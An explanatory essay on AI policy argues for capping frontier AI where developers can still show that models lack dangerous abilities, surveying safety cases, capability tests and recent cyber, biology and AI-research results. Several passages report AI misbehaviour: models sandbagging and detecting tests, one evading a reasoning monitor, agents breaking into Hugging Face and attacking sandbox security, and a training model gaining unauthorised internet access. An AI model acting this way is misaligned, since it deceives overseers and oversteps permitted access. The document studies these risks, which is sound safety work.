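# Capping frontier AI at the level where developers can still show it lacks dangerous abilities

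## What would it mean to cap AI where inability can still be shown?

A capability ceiling for artificial intelligence is a limit that developers may not exceed until they meet stated conditions. One possible ceiling is the highest level at which a developer can still show that a model is too weak to do serious harm, even if the model or its user tried. Up to that level, safety rests on the model's weakness, which outsiders can test. The safety of more capable models depends on safeguards holding and on the models behaving well, and developers have far less practice at proving either.

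A safety case, a term from safety engineering, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Operators in nuclear power and aviation write them before major decisions, and a reviewer then looks for flaws. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following set design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case instead requires the company to show that the risk is acceptable, to a reviewer who assumes the system is unsafe until convinced. *Affirmative safety* (2024) applies the same burden to AI developers, who would have to present evidence that their activities keep risks below limits set by a regulator.

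There is still no settled standard for how much risk from an AI system is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model in which the developer must show less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the time a system is in use. Both numbers are illustrations, but for harms of roughly similar size and a period of one year, they differ by a factor of ten thousand.

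Critics within engineering also think safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. After the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues want both documents, with outside experts writing the risk case. With AI, unlike with reactors, the danger may come from a human or artificial adversary looking for gaps in the argument.

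### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds and explain them by asking how one might show that a robber won't steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even if it or its user tried, just as an infant who cannot walk could not commit a robbery. The claim must hold in any realistic setting, including one where nobody is watching and the developer has removed every restriction.

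In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model might do harm if it were unrestricted, but claims that monitoring, filters and isolation prevent it, as jail would stop a capable robber. In a trustworthiness argument, the model is like a robber who is free and able to steal but reliably obeys the law, so the developer has to establish how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers at least as credible as human experts to judge that other AI systems are safe, much as the owner of the diamond might rely on the word of a security firm's manager. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the arguments in this order as models grow stronger.

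Inability comes first among safety arguments because it is easy to show. The evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a harmful task or a safe stand-in for one. Clymer and colleagues rate these evaluations "strong" on practicality, meaning that a leading company could do the work within a year without fundamental research. They also rate them "strong" on the confidence they could give, meaning that they might reduce risk to an acceptable level without any other argument. The developer doesn't need to know what goals the model has or whether the monitoring software works. If the model's abilities fall far enough short of dangerous ones, even theft of the model matters little.

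They rate the argument "weak" on a third scale, how far it extends to more powerful systems, because useful and dangerous abilities overlap. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet, which is one of the dangers developers test for. The argument runs into trouble before systems reach that level, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after release. A developer therefore needs a wide gap between what the model can do and what would be dangerous, and each new generation narrows that gap.

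### The reasoning for a ceiling

The case for a ceiling at this level runs as follows.

1. Inability arguments expire as capability grows.
2. The arguments that would replace them are not yet strong enough.
3. Developers will not stop on their own when inability runs out.
4. So regulators should hold capability at the level where inability arguments still work, until better evidence exists.

The conclusion also assumes that a ceiling can be enforced and that its drawbacks would be smaller than the danger it removes. The list omits both claims, but the premises it does include are contestable enough to examine first.

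The least disputed of these points is that inability arguments eventually stop working. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considered a hypothetical model that had triggered tests for sabotage abilities, and concluded that its developers could no longer make a simple case from lack of capability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) re-examines a safety case taken from Google DeepMind that had rested on inability, and lists the objections that remain open. One is that a model aware of its situation could recognise a test and change its behaviour. The paper rates this objection as a high-severity problem for the inability part of the case and irrelevant to the parts about control, and finds strong reasons to delete the inability part altogether.

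This helps the case for a ceiling but also complicates it. If the tests are flawed, a regulator cannot find the level where developers can still show inability just by running more tests. The ceiling would have to be set well below the suspected danger, where models are too weak to mislead their testers.

Whether the other arguments are too weak depends on how much assurance one demands. One AI safety researcher has considered a demanding standard, under which a company must show that it adds less than about a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of control) over its lifetime. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, he puts the chance that they can show this at under 20%.

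He argues that the company would have to keep its model safe from theft by the most capable state hackers, which he thinks no AI company is likely to manage in time. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and waits for an opportunity to act on them. Even if all the available evidence were favourable, which he considers unlikely, he would still put the probability of scheming at around 3%, twelve times the whole risk budget. Control measures would have to close the gap, and he sees perhaps a 40% chance that they can't reduce the risk tenfold without making the company uncompetitive.

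On his optimistic estimate, earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of work to the missing safety research. Five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need high-assurance safety cases of their own.

These are one person's judgements, and they depend heavily on the 0.25% bar. He grants that a case for 5% risk would be more feasible, though still hard on security grounds. A larger problem with using the argument to support a ceiling is that it concerns AI that beats the best human experts at nearly everything, whereas inability arguments fail at much lower capability levels. Models between those levels can do serious harm, but good control measures might still contain them. A ceiling set at the point where developers can no longer show inability would forbid these models too, so its defenders have to show that control is inadequate even for them.

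Clymer and colleagues found no argument that scored full marks on all three of practicality, strength and reach, although monitoring was among the best. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and left cases for more capable systems to future research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper from academic safety engineering, calls for a rethink of existing approaches to safety cases about AI alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend).

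OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the company doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that during research the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends on isolating its models. It also concedes that isolation alone is not enough, as shown by an incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore combines several imperfect protections. That may well be adequate for some models above the inability line, but it is harder to audit than a demonstration that a model lacks the dangerous ability.

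The same researcher thinks developers will not stop on their own. He expects that a company that waited for a high-assurance case would wait many years and would no longer be able to compete. He doubts that companies would pause even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year.

He also thinks that the more responsible companies probably should not hold back alone. A careful company with powerful models can use them to reduce the risk from other companies' models, and it loses that chance if it drops out of the race. But the managers of a less careful company can convince themselves that the same argument applies to them. His reasoning is not an objection to a limit that binds all the major developers at once, but he thinks governments are unlikely to act strongly enough to impose one in the near term. Someone can therefore accept that safety cases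 will fall short and that companies will continue anyway, and still not expect a cap.

Events in late 2026 complicate the premise. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

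So developers do sometimes stop, but they have not stopped for nearly as long as the missing evidence might take to gather. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* that by "pacing" he does not mean "stopping". In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Amodei argues that voluntary action by single companies will not suffice. The premise holds in a narrower form: developers will pause for weeks or months, and they want rules that bind their rivals.

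### Pauses, thresholds and licences

A full pause halts frontier development, while a ceiling lets developers keep selling, studying and refining models below it, and the ceiling can rise. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* describes a ceiling that rises in steps. A regulator holds back training runs of the next size until researchers have had time to study models of the present size and use them to build tests. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) floated a speed limit instead, an agreed limit on how much capability could grow each year. This would delay every level of capability without making any of them conditional on evidence.

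People confuse ceilings most easily with capability thresholds, which many companies already have. A threshold is a level of ability that triggers duties, such as tighter security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve companies with published policies on testing for severe risks and mitigating them. A developer whose model crosses a threshold adds the safeguards and continues, usually deciding for itself that they are good enough. A ceiling forbids developers from going past a level of ability until the conditions for raising the ceiling are met. OpenAI's 2026 proposal uses the word "thresholds" for what are in substance ceilings, because developers would agree not to pass them before showing that they can monitor their models.

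Under case-by-case licensing, a regulator decides separately whether to approve each model or use. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed licences for large data centres and for applications that build on approved models. The weakness of licensing is that it can exist without any settled line. In June 2026 a former White House staffer complained, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, that a US executive order had in effect created a licensing system, and that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get approval. A ceiling would at least tell developers in advance where they must stop. Licensing and a ceiling can also be combined, as in ControlAI's proposal, where the licensing regulator would bar any system for which no robust safety case can be made.

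### What a ceiling could limit

Developers build a model in stages, and a limit on one stage can miss progress made in another. In pretraining, the model learns to predict vast amounts of data, mainly text and code. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape and extend what the model does. These stages can matter a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason step by step.

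The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The imaginary model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to pretrain. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. A data centre running at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, the speed at which ControlAI would require a licence, would need about 32 years to pretrain that model.

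A regulator could set a hard cap on the computation that goes into a model. Keep the Future Human describes computation as much easier to control than the abilities of unpredictable software. The regulator could also bar developers from exceeding an agreed capability score, and OpenAI has suggested basing such a limit on how well a model predicts text. Or it could limit how much AI systems may do without people, especially in building their own successors. Amodei wants a waiting period before a much stronger model may help with that work.

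## How can a developer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

For several years AI companies justified their releases by arguing, mostly implicitly, that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Lawrence Chan of METR says in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that they relied on low test scores. They reasoned that a model that can't pass a biology quiz can hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. The weak point is the inference from failing the quiz to being unable to help with a weapon. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out all such steps for one danger, cyberattacks, so that a reviewer could dispute them one at a time.

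### From the top claim to a test score

The template's top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until it reaches ones that can be settled with evidence, such as a score on a set of exercises. Each time it breaks down a claim, the developer must also defend a side claim, for instance that the exercises are a fair substitute for real attacks. Goemans and colleagues want developers to openly list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

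They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet turn test results into a reliable estimate of risk. So this kind of inability argument can't show that a model meets a numerical limit, such as one chance in ten million per year.

The developer next separates familiar kinds of attack from novel ones. Tests cover only the familiar kinds. For novel attacks, the developer has to monitor what happens after release, revise the safety case when something new appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues say this could fail because harm may occur faster than anyone notices it, and because a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

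The familiar attacks then become specific "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The template has seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state. One example is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000, several weeks and little or no knowledge of security. Suppose this analyst wants to break into a water company's network with a model's help. The model gives "uplift" if it lets the analyst perform like someone in the next tier up, an apprentice with one to three years of security work. The developer has to show that the model doesn't do this.

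Goemans and colleagues start with weak attackers because they want developers to test at least the easiest route to serious harm. They reason that a model that can't help with this route is unlikely to help with anything harder. This greatly reduces testing, but it assumes that the same tasks are easy for models and people. A model might be poor at the routine steps a weak attacker needs help with and still be useful to an expert who can do those steps alone. A cautious developer would also test some of the harder cases.

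The developer can't let the analyst attack a real water company, so it needs proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a hidden string of text in a practice system. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses and another whether it can exploit them. Grading is simple, because the player either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well real analysts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search to help them.

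The developer can defend its choice of exercises by citing expert opinion or experiments with people at each skill level, but neither is very solid evidence. Volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose exercises the model does badly on. Separate scores for finding and exploiting weaknesses may also understate what the analyst could do with both abilities together.

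The developer then decides how to run the exercises. The model can attempt them alone or with hints from a person, or volunteers who resemble the analyst can attempt them with the model's help. The developer may need to test more than one setting, because an analyst who can program might build an automated agent around the model, which might do better than the analyst would by chatting with the model.

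The last part is a result, such as the model with a human helper scoring no higher than the apprentices at finding weaknesses. An independent reviewer can check the records for mistakes, and the developer must show that the testers got as much out of the model as a real attacker could.

If every link holds, the low score supports the claim at the top. But some links rest on no evidence. For example, the template assumes that its authors have identified all the main reasons why testers might underrate a model. It also treats claims as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. Doing so could lower confidence in the conclusion. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

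### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single verified success proves that a model can do a task. Failures only make the ability less likely, and they do so slowly.

Suppose a model fails all 30 independent trials of an exercise. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.095. So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is no higher than about 9.5%. At that rate, someone with 50 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.905<sup>50</sup>, or about 99%.

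The developer would need about 15,000 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries is below 1%. That many tests are hardly practical when an exercise takes hours.

The 9.5% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. Attackers also can't always try 50 times, since defenders may notice the early attempts. But the calculation can make the model look safer than the tests justify, because it assumes that test runs are independent, and they rarely are. If the testers wrote a bad prompt, all 30 runs may fail for the same reason, and another thousand runs with that prompt would add very little evidence.

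The template requires only a score below the apprentices', not a score of zero, but the same uncertainty applies. If a model solves 6 of 30 comparable exercises (20%), its true rate could be as high as about 36% at 95% confidence. If apprentices solve 30%, the developer can't safely claim that the model is worse than the apprentices.

High scores on tests of dangerous abilities take away evidence that a model is safe, even though they may not prove that it is dangerous. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer. Developers can write harder tests, but those are slower and more expensive to run, and models come to score highly on them too.

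### Weak elicitation and later improvements

Testers may underrate a model's abilities if they don't use it well. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts, outside tools or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as a way to avoid underestimating what people could do with a model.

How much effort testers need to make depends on the attacker. For the analyst with $1,000, Goemans and colleagues would accept fairly limited elicitation. For a state's hackers, testers should use the best methods known: give the model a web browser and other tools, build an agent around it, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). They should keep adjusting all of this on practice exercises until performance stops improving, then give the full records to an independent reviewer.

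This reply is good for attackers with few resources but weaker for states. A state may know of software weaknesses that the testers have never seen, and could train the model on better examples than the testers had.

Even the best testers can only find out what a model can do with existing techniques, but the safety case has to hold for as long as people can use the model. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

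A developer can allow for later improvements by leaving a safety margin. If apprentices solve 30% of the exercises, the developer might have to cap the model at 10%, so that it could improve quite a lot after release and still fall short of them. Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds of this kind to account for both later improvements and attackers with better data than the testers, but they don't say how wide the margin should be. It would have to exceed whatever later tools and training could add, so setting it requires a forecast of those gains.

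Measuring a margin also requires a stated limit, and developers don't always give one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams using the model would have needed 15 working days to match their results without it, up from 8.4 days for teams using Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but he can't tell what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much margin is left.

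### Models that recognise tests

Better tools and wider margins help less if the model behaves differently under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance that hides what a model can do. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging strategically. Researchers have since found a good deal of evaluation awareness but much less evidence of sandbagging.

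*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the evaluation awareness of Chinese models rose from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

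Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise a test when someone asks them whether they are in one. They regard this as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. A model that recognises a test also may not act on that knowledge.

OpenAI has compared how models behave in tests and in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen gave six models a test of whether they respect warnings, and looked for similar situations in anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

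All six models did worse when they suspected a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guess about its purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in their material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the tests to real cases only roughly.

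A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

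Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards. In 43% of audit records, Anthropic's tools linked an internal sign of test awareness to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

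These results bear on inability arguments only indirectly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and peralice studied what models choose to do, while an inability argument is about what they can do. None of the three found a model hiding a dangerous ability. Still, if results can vary so much with a model's guess about a test's purpose, a model might score too low on an ability test without intending to deceive. It might also score too high by exploiting its knowledge that it is being tested.

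The best evidence on sandbagging comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which reports a contest led by the UK institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The three honest models had odd habits meant to confuse the investigators. A second team had 160 hours of work to find out which models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and wrongly accusing all three honest models.

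The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two correctly, but training on a single correct example of the tested task brought the sandbagging models back to full performance. The honest models sometimes improved too, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. For an inability argument, though, a developer needs only the highest score the model can reach, whatever the reason for the earlier low one.

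So developers can respond to sandbagging by training the model on the test tasks before trusting a low score. But training on different tasks didn't work, so testers need correct examples of the tasks they are testing. They have these for capture-the-flag exercises, but may not for a break-in that takes several weeks or an attack no human has managed. Taylor and colleagues also built their sandbagging models by training them to respond to a password, and a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might resist the training.

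### What a ceiling needs from the tests

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Close to the threshold, a small doubt about the exercises, the pass mark or the model's honesty could reverse the conclusion.

A ceiling low enough to allow for these doubts will forbid some harmless models, and it will forbid more of them if the tests are worse. The regulator should choose the exercises and the pass mark before it sees any results, because a developer that chooses them afterwards can usually find a version its model fails.

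The developer also needs evidence before training starts, when there is no model to test. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for decisions about release, but a ceiling forbids a developer even to build a model that fails the inability test. Once such a model exists, someone could steal it or the company could use it internally. Before training, the developer can extrapolate from smaller models of the same family, and Goemans and colleagues suggest tracking how scores change with scale as some evidence against sudden jumps. It then has to test unfinished versions during training and stop when one reaches the margin. This would fit normal practice in safety engineering, where, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case runs from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

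Tests run early in training may also give more trustworthy scores, though the unfinished model is weaker than the final one. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose outputs mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. A sudden drop in a score that had been rising would be worth investigating.

Testing has to continue after release too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring access. Those failures concerned the model's behaviour, but short tests could also miss abilities that emerge only over long tasks.

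OpenAI could pause access because the model was running on its own computers. If a retest shows that an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has passed the ceiling, the developer can't recall the copies. The original margin for such models therefore has to cover every improvement that anyone might make later.

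## Have current models already passed that level?

Current models have passed that level in cybersecurity. In biology, developers can no longer rule out that their models would help someone make a known weapon, but nobody has shown that they would. Developers still argue that their models can't do the harder tasks of devising new biological weapons or doing AI research without people.

As of December 2026, most of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. When a company announces that a model has reached a capability threshold, it may have seen the model do the dangerous task, or it may only lack enough evidence to show that the model can't. An inability argument fails in both cases, because the developer has the burden of proof. But a government deciding whether to take a model away from people who already use it would want to know which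 of the two had happened.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has cyber thresholds called High and Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

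OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

One of its tests was ExploitBench, in which a model must exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days during the test.

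Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These demonstrations don't depend on a pass mark. The label is still debatable, since OpenAI's definition requires "many" critical systems and the company has described only a few, but later results make this less important. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model, released to selected customers in November, to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to help write working exploits for 588 unknown flaws in Linux. People were involved in that work,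 so it is better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the model than of what the model could do alone.

Breaking into one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. The AI Security Institute tests whole attacks on a simulated target, called an attack range, that has 32 steps. If a model succeeded at each step 95% of the time and could not retry, it would finish all 32 only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, which is a good reason not to set a ceiling just below the point of success.

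In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while running ExploitGym, a test in which models write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, and at the time OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical. If a break-in at an outside company counts as serious harm, the Critical threshold is too high to serve as an inability ceiling.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That may be right, but it is a control argument. The company also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never tried. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends on that behaviour and on layers of monitoring. The company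 concedes that finding no failures in its tests does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings.

In another escape in September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Anthropic draws its line elsewhere, with an upper cyber threshold that requires fully autonomous operations with new attack methods and the ability to adapt and stay hidden. It holds that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is below that threshold. The model found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws in the company's own test, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried had missed one in six of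 the confirmed bugs Mythos found. As with the biology tests, Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

A regulator could not simply adopt the companies' own thresholds, because two models that both find previously unknown flaws can fall on different sides of them. This disagreement hardly matters for an inability ceiling, because both companies reserve their strongest cyber tools for vetted users. That would make little sense if they thought the models were too weak to help an attacker.

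### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it was somewhat uncertain about CB-2. It came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2.

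OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, a level that also concerns helping novices with known threats, but it calls this a precaution. It compared Astra's scores on four tests of laboratory knowledge with those of human experts. Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, above the 31% mark that OpenAI derived from expert scores. It scored 41% on open-ended questions about errors in published procedures, below the mark of 54%.

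Astra passed another of the four only because of how OpenAI counts refusals. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the expert mark of 80%, but it refused many others. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible way to find the model's highest possible score, but it can't show that the model would have correctly answered the questions it refused. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people may still change its conclusion.

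Hong and colleagues ran such a study, a randomised trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of the people with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were nearly equal in size, four people succeeded with AI help and five without it.

The result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot turns a beginner into a weapon-maker, although high scores on written tests had suggested that models could help a lot. But with so few successes, the trial can't exclude an increase of six or seven percentage points, which would roughly double the success rate. The models tested were also more than a year older than Astra and Mythos 5.2, and CB-1 concerns people with some technical training. The best reading is that developers can't rule out this kind of help, but nobody has demonstrated it.

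People do seem to be trying to use current models to develop biological weapons. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. The report is evidence about the scientists' intentions, but it doesn't establish how much Claude helped them.

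For new weapons, the developers still rely on low scores. OpenAI has four tests of biological design, and Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four. In one, on predicting how well altered virus shells will package genetic material, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. In another, on which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, a version of the model trained not to refuse scored 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI admits that it had difficulty setting these thresholds, and for the three newest tests it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

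Anthropic had teams of biologists work on open-ended projects with Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. But 27 of the 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Saving experts time is different from replacing them, so CB-2 looks like a reasonable judgment, though not by a wide margin.

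OpenAI's experiments on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, weaken any conclusion drawn from low scores. Astra's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperformed in the weapons tests. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed without being told to.

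### AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns whether AI has doubled the pace at which the company's models improve. In September the company still said Mythos 5.1 was speeding up research in line with existing trends.

In a May review, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to show much about overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

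METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

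On those central figures, AI alone has not quite doubled the pace. It accounts for more than half of a 90% speed-up, so between 45% and 90%. But the upper end of the range around those figures would put it past the threshold.

Anthropic estimated 1.88 for Mythos 5.2, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Anthropic still said that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz objects that an estimate this close to 2 can't rule out 2. He is right if the question is whether the developer can show that the model lacks the ability, though the figures don't prove that the doubling has happened.

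A day after the date on the system card, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are compatible because the filing was about the company's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the acceleration.

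Others think models have already passed this level. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

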